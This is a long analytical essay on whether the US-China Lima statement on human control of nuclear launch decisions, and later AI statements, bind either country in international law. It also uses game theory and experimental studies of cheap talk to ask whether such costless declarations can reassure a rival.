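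On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued a rule restricting Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips and servers. The rule targets companies that rent computing power in foreign data centres because they cannot buy the chips. According to Mint, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Bessent, the Treasury secretary, was preparing the dialogue at the time. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the Chinese scholar He Weiwen told Global Times that the United States needed to take concrete steps to undo the damage.

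None of this breached the published statements, because they contain no promise about chips or the pace of development. Bessent made this point when he said that human involvement in military operations had "nothing to do with competition". A country can race to build the best models and still require an officer to approve an attack. But in the same interview he called Chinese models "dangerous" and said the best defence was for American companies to stay ahead. That view would make it hard to share much about testing methods or safeguards, which he had named ten days earlier as subjects for the dialogue.

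Military plans are more relevant to Bessent's claim. On 30 September Pete Hegseth, the American secretary of war, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, Frudd reported. The command could still comply with Bessent's rule if people approved its major operations. In June Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills to preserve human judgment and accountability in the use of military AI, but neither has passed. Comparable Chinese plans are less visible.

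The rivalry may also limit how far the dialogue can go. According to VOA, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship could allow. He argued that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. He still thought talks could help each government understand the risks. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University set a similarly modest aim for November, to begin a conversation about how each country sees those risks.

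It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place, because neither Xinhua's account of Shenzhen, carried by Global Times, nor the reports of Bessent's CNBC interview mention a session of the dialogue. The Straits Times expected the presidents to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in December, for the fourth time that year.

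## Whether matched statements bind in law

Mirrored declarations could legally bind the United States and China in two ways. Together, they could form an agreement that each country owes it to the other to keep. Or each declaration could be a unilateral promise, which binds the government that made it even if nobody accepts it or promises anything in return. In both cases, judges ask whether the government intended to take on a legal duty.

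A dispute over the Lima sentence is unlikely to reach a judge because neither country accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court. The tests for whether a statement is binding still matter, since government lawyers use them to advise on what a leader may do.

### Communiqués and minutes as agreements

Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty can have any title and can consist of one document or "two or more related instruments". Publishing two readouts separately therefore does not prevent them from being a treaty. Governments often conclude treaties by exchanging letters. China is a party to the convention, and the United States, though not a party, treats much of it as customary law.

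The court considered a summit text in the Aegean Sea case. In May 1975 the Greek and Turkish prime ministers met in Brussels and released a joint communiqué directly to the press. It recorded that they had decided the court should resolve their dispute over the Aegean seabed. Nobody signed or initialled it. When Greece sued the next year, it argued that "decided" was a word of obligation and that the communiqué gave the court jurisdiction. Turkey replied that a joint communiqué is not an agreement under international law.

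The International Court of Justice (1978) rejected Turkey's general claim, since it knew of no rule that prevents a communiqué from being a binding agreement to go to court. But it found, by 12 votes to 2, that the terms of this communiqué and the circumstances in which the governments had written it did not give the court jurisdiction. Turkey had said for months that it would go to court only jointly, under a special agreement defining the issues. The communiqué also brought forward a meeting of experts, which fitted poorly with an immediate commitment to be sued. Even Greece still called a special agreement "necessary" afterwards. The court left it to the two governments to decide what other effect the communiqué might have.

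In Qatar v. Bahrain (1994), the court reached the opposite result and found the minutes of a meeting binding. The foreign ministers of Bahrain, Qatar and Saudi Arabia had signed them in Doha in December 1990. The minutes provided that the Saudi king would continue to mediate in a territorial dispute until May 1991, after which the parties could take it to the court. Bahrain's minister later said he had meant only to record a political understanding. The court held that he could not say this after signing a text that listed commitments his government had accepted. A court therefore judges intention from the text and circumstances, not from an official's later account of what he privately meant.

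China has argued that political-looking texts were binding. It refused to take part in the arbitration that the Philippines brought over the South China Sea, but it published a position paper in December 2014. The paper argued that a 2002 declaration by China and the Southeast Asian states, together with a series of Chinese–Philippine joint statements, amounted to an agreement to settle the disputes only by negotiation. In its 2015 award on jurisdiction, the tribunal looked for a clear intention to create rights and obligations in the texts' wording, the circumstances of their adoption and the parties' later conduct. Foreign ministers had signed the declaration, and its parties "undertake" to resolve disputes peacefully. But the governments had adopted it after failing to agree on a binding code of conduct, and officials had called it a political document. The tribunal held that neither the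 declaration nor the joint statements were binding agreements on how to settle the disputes. China rejects the tribunal's rulings, but having made that argument, it would be in an awkward position if it claimed that joint statements can never bind.

In Bolivia v. Chile (2018), Bolivia, which lost its coast to Chile in a nineteenth-century war, claimed that Chile had a duty to negotiate Bolivian access to the Pacific. It relied on notes, minutes and declarations from about a century of diplomacy. These included two communiqués that resembled a mirrored declaration, which the countries' foreign ministers issued separately in November 1986. The court pointed out that the communiqués were separate documents with different wording, and that neither mentioned sovereign access to the sea. Bolivia also relied on a 1975 declaration in which both presidents agreed to continue a dialogue on problems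 such as Bolivia's lack of a coast. The court accepted that a signed declaration of this kind could be a treaty, but found the language political and saw no legal commitment to negotiate. It rejected Bolivia's whole claim by 12 votes to 3.

The English wording of the nuclear clause is the same in both Lima readouts, so the clause would pass one of the tests that the 1986 communiqués failed. The identical wording shows that the governments agreed on a sentence, but not whether they accepted a legal duty.

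### The International Law Commission's current work

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, is trying to clarify the distinction between binding and non-binding agreements. In *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, Fife (2026), chair of the Commission's drafting committee, presented five draft conclusions. They define a non-binding agreement as one made in writing that "as such" creates no rights or obligations under international law. If the text does not indicate the participants' intent, the conclusions require weighing other elements together, case by case. The committee deferred listing those elements to a later session.

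A clause stating that a text is not legally binding normally settles the matter unless other provisions contradict it. The Lima readouts have no such clause. According to Fife, some members opposed inferring that an agreement is binding because it lacks such a clause, so on their view the omission would not support a claim that Lima created a legal duty.

The Lima sentence may fall outside the commission's project. The project's special rapporteur, Mathias Forteau, stressed that it covers documents containing commitments, not every political agreement. In the Lima sentence, the presidents agree that something is needed, which is arguably less than a commitment.

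### Promises by one government alone

In the Nuclear Tests cases (1974), Australia and New Zealand sued France over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. While the cases were pending, the French president, his office and two ministers said publicly that the 1974 series would be the last of its kind. The court examined what these statements said, who had made them and in what circumstances. It held that they bound France, even without acceptance or a promise in return. But the court said that a statement binds a state only if the state intended to be bound, and that judges should interpret a statement narrowly if it limits a state's freedom to act.

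The International Law Commission's 2006 Guiding Principles summarize the law on unilateral declarations. Such a declaration can create legal obligations if a state makes it publicly and shows a will to be bound. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can make these declarations on any subject, and other representatives only within their area of competence. A declaration may be oral or written, and may be addressed to one state or the whole international community. It creates obligations only if its terms are clear and specific. Once bound, the state may not revoke it arbitrarily.

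The rule on competence weakens any legal claim based on Bessent's account of Shenzhen, since a treasury secretary has no evident authority to bind his country on how its armed forces operate.

In Frontier Dispute (1986), a chamber of the same court was much more cautious about unilateral promises. An African mediation commission had taken up a border dispute between Burkina Faso and Mali. In April 1975 Mali's head of state told a news agency that his government would comply even if the commission decided that the frontier ran through Bamako, Mali's capital. Burkina Faso argued that this remark bound Mali.

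The chamber asked why Burkina Faso and Mali had not concluded an agreement if they meant to be bound. France had a reason not to negotiate one in 1974, because a settlement with Australia or New Zealand could have undermined its claim that the tests were lawful. But nothing had stopped Burkina Faso and Mali from accepting the commission's findings by what the chamber called the normal method, a formal agreement on the basis of reciprocity. Because they had not, the chamber found no grounds for giving the interview legal effect. It added that a declaration addressed to nobody in particular required even more caution.

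This reasoning applies closely to Lima. The American and Chinese governments negotiated the sentence for roughly a year and their presidents met in person, so they could have written a reciprocal agreement if they had wanted one. An agreement would have exposed a disagreement between China and Russia, which by Jake Sullivan's account China wanted to avoid, but the published sentences exposed it too. An agreement could have damaged France's legal position in the earlier case, but neither country had that problem in Lima.

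Under Frontier Dispute, states that could make an agreement can still make unilateral promises, but their intention to be bound is harder to infer because an agreement would have been a more obvious way to express it.

### The Lima sentence under both tests

The presidents' authority is the easiest premise to establish, since a head of state can bind a country by agreement or by promise. White House staff presumably wrote the American readout, and Biden did not sign it, but one of the French statements of 1974 also came from the president's office. China could dispute whether a readout is Biden's own statement, but the sentence records what both presidents affirmed. The texts were also clearly public, since both governments posted them online, though publicity matters mainly for a unilateral promise.

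The Lima wording is much weaker than France's. France announced what it would do, and anyone could tell if it broke its word, whereas the presidents in Lima only affirmed a need. The White House readout uses "affirmed the need" three times, once in a sentence that includes promoting AI for good. If affirming the need to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons created a legal duty to do so, as one could argue, it would be hard to explain why the same phrase did not also create a duty to promote AI for good, a duty nobody seems to claim exists.

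Neither text names an addressee. The negotiations make it plausible that each government was speaking to the other, which would help show an agreement. A unilateral promise can be made to the whole world, but after *Frontier Dispute* a court would want stronger evidence that a general statement was a promise.

The intention to be bound is the weakest premise on either test. Sullivan told reporters that day that he "obviously" had no assurance that the next administration would implement the agreement. A legal duty would have bound the United States whoever was president, so an official who thought he had just negotiated one would probably have said so. His answer was public and given at the time, unlike the Bahraini minister's explanation. There is less evidence of China's intention, but its readout is no closer to the language of obligation.

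The Lima sentence very probably does not bind either country in law, as an agreement or as a unilateral promise. The best evidence that it does is the length of the negotiation. Governments do not usually spend a year on words they consider meaningless, and China's reluctance suggests it expected the sentence to have consequences. But those consequences could have been entirely political, as they were for many of the texts that Bolivia cited. A secret negotiating record might strengthen the case that the countries intended to be bound, but the vague wording would remain an obstacle.

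### "Agreed to establish"

The September 2026 texts, in which the countries agree to establish a channel for AI incidents, come closer to treaty language. Both governments report an agreement to take an action that is at least recognizable. In his separate opinion in the Aegean Sea case, Judge Tarazi wrote that the word "decision" in the Brussels communiqué recorded the agreement the parties had reached. One could read "agreed" in the September texts the same way.

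The majority in that case did not consider one strong verb enough, and it doubted that Turkey would have accepted such a commitment in wide and imprecise terms. The September wording on the channel is similarly imprecise, and nobody has published a signed version. Even if the wording were binding, it would probably require the governments only to set up some channel or negotiate about it in good faith, so a country could comply without ever using the channel.

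The two governments can write more definite texts. The White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Geneva* (2025), issued after talks that May, states that "The Parties commit to take the following actions by May 14, 2025". Whether this trade statement is legally binding is a separate question, but it identifies who must act and by when. The absence of similar language in September suggests that the governments did not intend to create a legal duty about AI incidents either. Intention is again the weakest premise in the case for a duty, though that case is stronger than it was at Lima.

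The two texts sometimes differ. After the May 2026 summit, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer*, the White House added the phrase "on the basis of fairness and reciprocity", which the Chinese readouts lacked. The two governments could have agreed at most on what both texts contained. The added phrase could therefore bind the United States only as a unilateral promise, and it is too vague to be a binding one.

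### "Consensus" and "common understanding"

Chinese officials often describe what leaders agree on as 共识 (*gongshi*), which official English translations render as "consensus" or "common understanding". In English, "consensus" suggests a shared opinion, but Chinese officials also use *gongshi* for something governments must carry out. Xinhua's *China, U.S. have confirmed details on framework for implementing Geneva trade talks* (2025) reports that trade teams had settled details for implementing the "important consensus" that the two heads of state reached by telephone. The ICAS (2026) bulletin from Washington similarly describes Vice Premier He Lifeng, Bessent and the US trade representative discussing how to implement the important consensus of the May summit.

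The word has political weight because it refers to a decision at the highest level, which lower officials are expected to follow, but it is not evidence of a treaty. China's 1990 law on concluding treaties covers treaties, agreements and other documents of the same nature, so a document's label does not determine whether it is a treaty under Chinese law either.

The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs used the term "common understandings" in its English readout from Lima for seven principles of the relationship, such as treating each other with respect and preventing conflict, and said that the two sides were ready to uphold them. The nuclear sentence appears two paragraphs later with no such label or promise. The difference might be stylistic, but it does not support the idea that China regarded the nuclear sentence as the firmer commitment.

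### Legal effects of a non-binding text

A non-binding text can still affect how lawyers interpret a treaty. Under the Vienna Convention, lawyers consider what the parties later agreed about the treaty's meaning and how they applied it. According to Fife, some members of the drafting committee pointed out that an agreement does not have to be binding to count as subsequent practice.

The Lima sentence is currently of little use for interpreting treaties, because no treaty between the United States and China regulates human control of nuclear launches. Both belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but two governments cannot establish a shared interpretation for its roughly 190 parties. If the two countries later concluded a treaty containing the words "human control", each could cite the Lima sentence as evidence of what they had meant, although it would be limited evidence because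 it does not define the phrase.

A government might also invoke estoppel, the rule that a state may not go back on a clear representation if another state has reasonably relied on it and suffered as a result. Suppose China had cancelled an automatic retaliation system because it trusted the American statement at Lima, and the United States then built one. China could claim that its reliance had lost it a military advantage. It would have to show that the statement was clear enough to rely on and that it had cancelled the system because of the statement, and proving this would mean disclosing nuclear secrets. Bolivia's estoppel argument against Chile failed because Bolivia had not shown that it changed its position to its own detriment or to Chile's advantage.

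Good faith governs how states carry out their existing obligations and explains why a unilateral promise can bind, but it does not turn an expression of opinion into a promise. The court refused to recognize a general rule that would have protected Bolivia's "legitimate expectations" of negotiations.

The International Law Commission has not yet worked through these effects. In its 2025 report, it assigned the possible legal implications of non-binding agreements to Forteau's third report. *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the Second and Third Reports* (2026) gives the third report's date as 3 February 2026, but the draft conclusions Fife presented in June do not yet cover the subject.

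### Reporting to Congress

American law can require the State Department to give Congress a text that has no legal force internationally. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 originally covered only binding agreements that presidents had made without the Senate's approval as treaties. According to the Congressional Research Service (2023), the department's criteria excluded both non-binding commitments and arrangements that lacked enough "precision and specificity". The Lima sentence would probably have been excluded on both grounds.

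Congress amended the act in 2022 to require the department to report "qualifying non-binding instruments" as well. The change took effect in September 2023, fourteen months before Lima. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments*, a non-binding text with a foreign government qualifies if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on American foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of either foreign affairs committee writes to the secretary of state about it. In April 2025 the senior Democrat on the Senate committee used the second criterion to request the arrangements with El Salvador on detaining people removed from the United States, and the department then submitted the diplomatic notes.

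The Lima sentence could reasonably count as significant under the department's regulation, which lists factors such as importance to relations with another country, a new commitment or risk for the entire nation, and public or congressional interest. It is less clear that a readout counts as an instrument at all. Its title alone would not exclude it, since the State Department's *Information described in 1 USC 112b(a)(1)(A)(iii) and (B)(iii)* (2026), a list of texts reported that January, includes a "Joint Fact Sheet" with Australia. But that was a joint text, whereas the White House issued the September 2026 fact sheet on China on its own.

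The act also exempts instruments made under the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. A military subject doesn't seem to be enough for the exemption, because the department has reported a multilateral political understanding on responsible military use of AI. Sullivan worked at the White House, so it would be hard to argue that the Lima statement was made under the Defense Department's authority.

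The Shenzhen understanding Bessent described could fall outside the act for another reason. The law requires officials to put oral international agreements in writing, but the Congressional Research Service finds no similar explicit requirement for oral non-binding ones. If Trump and Xi agreed only in conversation that humans should take part in military decisions, the department might have no text to send.

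It is unclear whether the department reported the Lima sentence or any of the 2026 statements. The January 2026 list has twelve entries, none with China, but it doesn't cover the months when any of these statements were made. By 22 September 2026, the department had published its statements of legal authority only up to July, before the Washington summit. If it treated the September texts as qualifying instruments, it would have until about late January 2027 to publish them.

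A missing entry would not prove much. The State Department bureau or the agency that negotiated a text first judges whether it is significant, and an under secretary then approves the list for Congress. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found in *International Commitments* that delays and incomplete information hindered reporting to Congress, and that some published information was difficult to find.

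Reporting the Lima sentence as a qualifying non-binding instrument would be evidence that the American government considered it non-binding, and would not make it binding. The report would also give Congress a text and an official to question about it.

### Whether a new government inherits the commitment

Legal obligations bind the state, so they survive a change of government. A new president can end an agreement under its terms or on other grounds that international law accepts, but cannot treat it as void because a predecessor made it. A new president also cannot arbitrarily revoke a predecessor's binding unilateral promise.

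A political commitment has no such protection. The Obama administration, for example, described the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a set of political commitments, and Trump withdrew the United States from it in 2018. On the Obama administration's view, he did not need to terminate a treaty first. Leaving still had consequences, as other governments protested and Iran later expanded its nuclear programme.

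The Lima sentence is in the same position. Trump did not inherit a legal duty from Biden, and he could drop the statement without notifying China. His administration has instead repeated the broader American policy on human control in statements at the UN, as its own policy and without tying it to Lima. Xi has remained in office, so China's commitment has not yet been through a change of leader, but a future Chinese leader would be as free as Trump to abandon it.

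## When a costless statement carries information

A government's promise can inform its rival even if the government is free to break it. Neither Washington nor Beijing can inspect the other's launch procedures, so each has to infer the other's intentions from what it says and does. The Lima sentence helped them do this only if a government that planned to automate its launch decisions would have been less willing to publish it.

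Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what others choose, use the term "cheap talk" for "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable messages that may affect the listener's beliefs" (Farrell and Rabin, 1996, *Cheap Talk*). The Lima sentence nearly fits this definition, but it took about a year to negotiate and may have lost China some goodwill in Moscow.

Farrell and Rabin argue that costless statements can be informative because speakers sometimes have a reason to tell the truth. In their example, a worker, Sally, knows her own ability, and a firm must give her either a demanding job or an undemanding one. If she prefers the job that suits her ability, she will tell the truth and the firm can believe her. If the demanding job pays so well that she wants it whatever her ability, she will always claim high ability, and the firm learns nothing. Her statement is costless in both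 cases, but only in the second could she gain by misleading the firm.

### How precise a biased speaker can be

Rivals' interests usually overlap in part. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a speaker who knows a number that the listener does not. The listener hears the speaker's message, then takes an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing only their own behaviour, the speaker in effect reports only which interval the number falls in. The further apart their interests are, the less precise the message the listener can believe.

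Suppose American tests have revealed how dangerous a new military use of AI is, on a scale from 0 to 1. China has not run the tests and regards every value as equally likely. China wants its level of caution to equal the danger, while the United States wants that level to be 1/20 higher. Both governments know about this bias. Each government's loss is the square of the gap between China's level of caution and the level it prefers China to have.

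China can't believe an exact American report of the danger. If the danger were 0.50 and China took American figures at face value, the United States would report 0.55. If China learned to subtract 0.05, the United States would report 0.60, and so on without end.

China can believe a rough report from the United States. Let "low" mean a danger below 2/15 (about 0.13), "medium" a danger between 2/15 and 7/15 (about 0.47), and "high" anything from there up to 1. China sets its caution at the midpoint of the reported interval, which is about 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73. If the true danger is 0.10, the United States would like China's caution to be 0.15. Saying "low" produces 0.07, and saying "medium" produces 0.30, which is further from 0.15. The United States would like to exaggerate a little, but it tells the truth because even "medium" would raise China's caution too much.

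At most three such words can work. At the boundary between two intervals, the speaker must be indifferent between the two words. With these preferences, that requires each interval to be longer than the one below it by four times the bias, which is 1/5 here. Three intervals of 2/15, 5/15 and 8/15 fill the scale exactly. Four intervals would have a total length of more than 0 + 1/5 + 2/5 + 3/5 = 6/5, but the scale's length is only 1. If the bias were 1/4 or more, even two intervals would not fit, and China would learn nothing from what the United States told it.

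Three messages is the maximum, but according to lecture slides from Columbia University, such a game also has an equilibrium for every smaller number, down to one. With one message, the listener ignores the speaker. Farrell and Rabin accept that ignoring cheap talk is always consistent with rationality, but they doubt that people who share a language behave that way when they have no reason to lie. People start from the literal meaning, then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

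The model gives a reason to take vague diplomatic language more seriously. A rough statement may be as precise as a rival would believe, in which case more precision would not have made it more informative. This could apply to the general passages on AI risk in the Lima texts, but it applies less well to the nuclear sentence, which is about what the two governments will do. Unlike a danger that someone has measured, a government's plans can change after it states them.

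### A choice between restraint and automation

Suppose two states each choose between restraint, which means leaving nuclear launch decisions to people, and automating those decisions. The table shows one state's payoff for each combination of its own choice and its rival's. The rival's payoffs follow the same pattern.

| | Rival restrains | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| State restrains | 4 | 0 |
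| State automates | 3 | 2 |

Both states do best if both restrain, but a state that restrains alone gets a payoff of 0 because it fears that a faster rival could strike before its leaders respond. Each state therefore does what it expects the other to do, whether that is restraint or automation. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch rabbits alone.

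Let *p* be the probability a state assigns to its rival restraining. Restraint then yields 4*p* on average, and automation yields 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is at least as good as automation when *p* is 2/3 or more, so a statement changes what the state does only if it moves *p* across 2/3. A shift from 0.5 to 0.7 is enough, since restraint then yields 2.8 and automation 2.7. A larger shift from 0.2 to 0.6 doesn't change the state's choice, and neither does one from 0.8 to 0.95.

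How much a statement shifts China's estimate depends on which kinds of government would make it. Suppose China initially thinks the United States is equally likely to restrain or to automate, and that an American government planning restraint would certainly publish a sentence like Lima's. If half of the governments planning automation would publish it too, the sentence raises China's estimate of restraint to 2/3. If more than half would, the estimate stays below the 2/3 threshold. If China's initial estimate were 0.2, the sentence would change its decision only if fewer than one in eight governments planning automation would publish it. So when distrust is deeper, a statement must be harder for an insincere government to make if it is to change the other side's decision.

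### Aumann's objection

The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that in games like this insincere players would all make the statement too. A state that plans to automate gets 3 if its rival restrains and 2 if its rival automates. It therefore wants its rival to restrain, just as a sincere state does, and has the same reason to promise restraint. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) quotes Aumann as saying that an agreement on the better outcome "conveys no information about what the players will do". On this view, China's estimate stays at 0.5 after Lima.

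Farrell and Rabin use two tests to separate the part of this argument they accept from the part they doubt. A message is self-committing if the speaker has a reason to carry it out once the listener believes it. A promise of restraint passes this test, because a state that expects its rival to restrain gets 4 by restraining and only 3 by automating. A message is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when it is true but not when it is false. The promise fails this test for the reason Aumann gives.

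Farrell and Rabin agree that the objection is strong but suspect, without offering proof, that cheap talk would still "do a good deal" to help the hunters cooperate. The best argument for their view, which Charness takes from an earlier paper by Farrell, is about timing. If a state has settled on automation before it speaks, Aumann's reasoning is compelling. But a state that is still undecided may expect its rival to believe its promise, and then its best choice is to keep it.

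### Tests of the objection

Charness tested the argument with 252 people in Barcelona, nearly all of them students. They played ten rounds with changing, anonymous partners. In each round, one member of the pair marked their intended action on a slip of paper, and then both chose. In one of the three stag hunts he used, as in the example above, the risky choice was worth making only if the partner was at least 2/3 likely to make it too. In the other two, that probability had to be about 0.86 or more.

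Senders promised the cooperative choice in 315 of 330 cases, and both players then made that choice in 282 of those 315. In the game with the 2/3 threshold, both players cooperated in 84 per cent of pairs with messages and 21 per cent of pairs without.

Charness also ran a prisoner's dilemma, in which a player does better by not cooperating whatever the partner does. Most senders still promised to cooperate, but only 7 of the 71 who promised did, and partners rarely believed the promises. A written promise alone was evidently not enough to make these students keep their word.

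When senders had to fix their own action before writing the message, and their partners knew this, the results were much less stable, with some groups cooperating in nearly every round and others in almost none. Both players cooperated in 68 of the 147 cases where the sender had promised to. Charness's strictest statistical test did not distinguish these results from those without messages.

Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing*, obtained results closer to Aumann's prediction from 160 people in Manchester. Both players typed an announcement at the same time, then chose. The researchers compared Aumann's payoffs with a similar game in which a player making the safe choice did not care what the partner did, and so had no reason to lie. Announcements were much the same in both games. In the game without a reason to lie, pairs agreed on the better outcome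 148 times and reached it 137 times. With Aumann's payoffs, they agreed on it 130 times and reached it 32 times. In the version published in 2001, Clark and colleagues again concluded that such agreements are fragile.

| Study and game | Who announced | Both cooperated, with messages | Both cooperated, without messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charness, three stag hunts | One player, before choosing | 86% | 16% |
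| Charness, one stag hunt | One player, after choosing | 38% | 13% |
| Charness, prisoner's dilemma | One player, before choosing | 2% | Not tested |
| Clark and colleagues, no reason to lie | Both players, before choosing | 70% | 2% |
| Clark and colleagues, Aumann's payoffs | Both players, before choosing | 18.5% | 5.5% |

Charness had Barcelona students play with the same payoffs as in Manchester but with one-way messages, and both players cooperated in 101 of 120 cases. The payoffs therefore do not explain why the two studies differ. He suggests that simultaneous announcements may be harder to interpret, that a handwritten message may be more credible than a computer one, or that the two groups of students may have held different beliefs about the people they played with.

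The experiments show that a self-serving promise can sometimes convey information, but they are weaker evidence about governments. A mirrored declaration resembles the Manchester design in that both sides speak, although diplomats who agree on wording beforehand avoid the confusion of conflicting announcements. It also resembles the Barcelona sessions in which the sender had already acted, because a government usually knows its plans for nuclear command years before its president meets a rival. Both similarities suggest that trust would be lower than the 86 per cent in the top row of the table.

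Another Manchester result suggests that a half-believed promise can do harm. With Aumann's payoffs, the share of pairs in which only one player cooperated rose from 27 per cent without announcements to 47 per cent with them. In the restraint game, a state that restrains itself alone gets 0, the worst possible payoff.

### Launch decisions and the race in AI capability

The stag hunt describes nuclear launch decisions only if a state that keeps people in charge would suffer badly when its rival does not. That seems doubtful in ordinary times. An automated system that launched by mistake would bring retaliation on its owner. If a rival automates its retaliation, killing its leaders is less likely to prevent a counterattack, but the rival gets no better at destroying the other side's missiles first, so the other side has little reason to automate too. If the payoff for restraint when the rival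 automates is 3 instead of 0, restraint is the better choice whatever the rival does.

Sullivan similarly writes that it would be hard to find a "reasonable person" who favoured handing control over nuclear weapons to AI. If he is right, China could believe the American half of the Lima sentence, because the United States had no reason to give AI that control. But China would also have kept people in charge without the statement, so believing it did not change how China handled launch decisions.

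The payoff from unilateral restraint could fall again if a government came to doubt that its leaders or missiles would survive a first strike. Such doubt is more plausible for China, which has far fewer warheads than the United States. The two governments would then be in a stag hunt, and an earlier statement by both could matter.

The race in AI capability looks more like the prisoner's dilemma. Here, "restraint" means slowing development or giving up a military use. If advancing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, because a clear lead brings lasting power, advancing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Both states would still prefer joint restraint, worth 4 to each, to a race worth 2 to each. But neither would keep a promise of restraint or believe the other's, as in Barcelona. American officials of both parties have described a lead in AI as something to protect, as one would expect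 if they saw the payoffs this way.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. Even sincere words may fail, because an aggressive government could "feign restraint" until it held a decisive advantage and then break its word. Intentions may also change when new people take office or when officials gain overwhelming power. China therefore has to judge future American governments, and the Biden administration's honesty in Lima is poor evidence about them.

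Patell and Guest are less pessimistic about cases where adversaries are uncertain. China may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States would gain it, or that it would use it to threaten China's survival. If so, a modest increase in trust might be enough to prevent an attack meant to stop American AI development.

The payoffs of the race also depend on how dangerous the technology is. If both governments came to believe that the winner might lose control of its own systems, the value of advancing alone could fall below 4, which would turn the race into a stag hunt. Reports about danger could therefore do more than promises of restraint. But each government would like its rival to be more cautious than the evidence warrants, so the rival could believe such reports only in rough terms, as in Crawford and Sobel's model.

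*Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words* compared players who heard a partner's stated intention with players who saw what the partner had done in the previous round, using the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and a third game. Hearing the intention helped more in games where the payoffs made it credible, while seeing the past action helped more in the others. If that result carries over to states, China would learn more about American restraint in the AI race from chip purchases and data centres than from summit texts.

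Early warning and decision support may fit the stag hunt best. Both governments might prefer slow, careful human checks on machine warnings, but each might rush them if it thought the other was rushing. A statement they believed could therefore change their behaviour. Read narrowly, the Lima sentence does not cover early warning or decision support, so it applies only to the part of nuclear command where the two governments needed reassurance least.

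### Reputation and reassurance

Aumann's objection assumes that an insincere state loses nothing by lying. Political scientists have proposed several reasons why it might lose something, besides punishment by its leader's own public. Each would make fewer insincere governments willing to publish the sentence, and a statement can change a rival's belief only if some insincere governments are unwilling to make it.

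Anne Sartori argues that costless statements can carry information because states value a reputation for honesty. When others catch a state bluffing, they discount its diplomacy for some time, and it has to use force or costly preparations to make a point that words could have made. A government that expects to need its credibility in a later dispute therefore has a reason to tell the truth in this one, even if a lie would bring a small gain.

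Her argument depends on other states finding out about the lie, so it supports the agreement to hold talks on AI better than it supports the nuclear sentence. A government that secretly automated its launch procedures could expect to keep its reputation for years. Reputation also helps only a state that others already trust, and Xi complained in Lima about what happens when the American side says one thing and does another.

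Andrew Kydd studies reassurance, meaning how a state that wants to cooperate can convince a wary rival that it does not plan to take advantage. He proposes a gesture that only a trustworthy state would risk. Suppose both states would get a payoff of 2 without reassurance. A trustworthy state with the original stag-hunt payoffs gains 2 if its rival believes it and restrains itself. An untrustworthy state with the race payoffs gains 3, because it then advances alone. If the gesture lowers either type of state's payoff by the same amount, any loss large enough to deter the untrustworthy state also deters the trustworthy one. The gesture therefore has to lower the untrustworthy state's payoff by more than 3 and the trustworthy state's by less than 2.

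A launch system that physically cannot fire until two officers act has this property, because a government that intends to keep officers in charge gives up little by adopting it, while one that has built its plans around software gives up a great deal. The Lima sentence required no such measure. On Kydd's account, a government could at most use the sentence to introduce one by telling its rival how to interpret it.

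### What China risked with Russia

Robert Trager's work on diplomacy, which is mainly about threats, suggests that a statement can also carry information because of how other governments may react to it. A state that threatens another may drive it to arm or to seek new allies, so a state that doesn't mean the threat has a reason to keep quiet. Listeners can therefore learn something from the words alone. The same reasoning can apply to a promise that offends a partner.

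Sullivan thought China was reluctant because talks with Washington would "open daylight" between Russia and China. If China expected to lose Russian goodwill over the Lima sentence, the sentence was not quite cheap talk.

Whether the loss from offending Moscow made the sentence informative about launch decisions depends on which kind of China would have accepted that loss. In the original stag hunt, suppose again that both states would automate without the statement. A China that meant to restrain would gain 2 from American restraint, while a China already set on automation would gain only 1. If offending Moscow meant a loss of 1.5, only the sincere China would sign, and the United States could infer a good deal from its signature. With the race payoffs, an insincere China would gain 3, so it would sign too. And if restraint is best for China in any case, its willingness to accept the loss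 reveals nothing new about who controls its missiles.

The launch decision probably belongs to the last case, so the American government could instead have learned from Lima that China was willing to irritate a partner for an agreement with Washington, or for its own standing as a responsible nuclear power. That is useful for planning further talks but little help in predicting what China would do in a crisis.

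There are also reasons to doubt that the cost to China was high. Sullivan doesn't report any Russian retaliation, and the leaders of all three countries adopted a declaration together in Shenzhen two years later. His phrase also refers to the talks themselves. If negotiating with Washington created the distance from Moscow, China had accepted much of the cost before it agreed to any wording. The best evidence for a real cost is China's long reluctance, but Russia was only one of the reasons Sullivan gave for it.

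Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, show that a second audience, in this case Russia, can make a speaker more or less honest with the first. In private, China could have assured Washington that it favoured human control and Moscow that it would not endorse American language. A public statement made it harder to say both. Goltsman and Pavlov (2008), in *How to Talk to Multiple Audiences*, find that a speaker who could not credibly inform either listener in private can sometimes do so in public.

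The undermining effect may explain why China declined the Seoul text in September 2024, even if it intended to keep people in charge. In that case, American officials who took the refusal as a sign of plans to automate would have been wrong.

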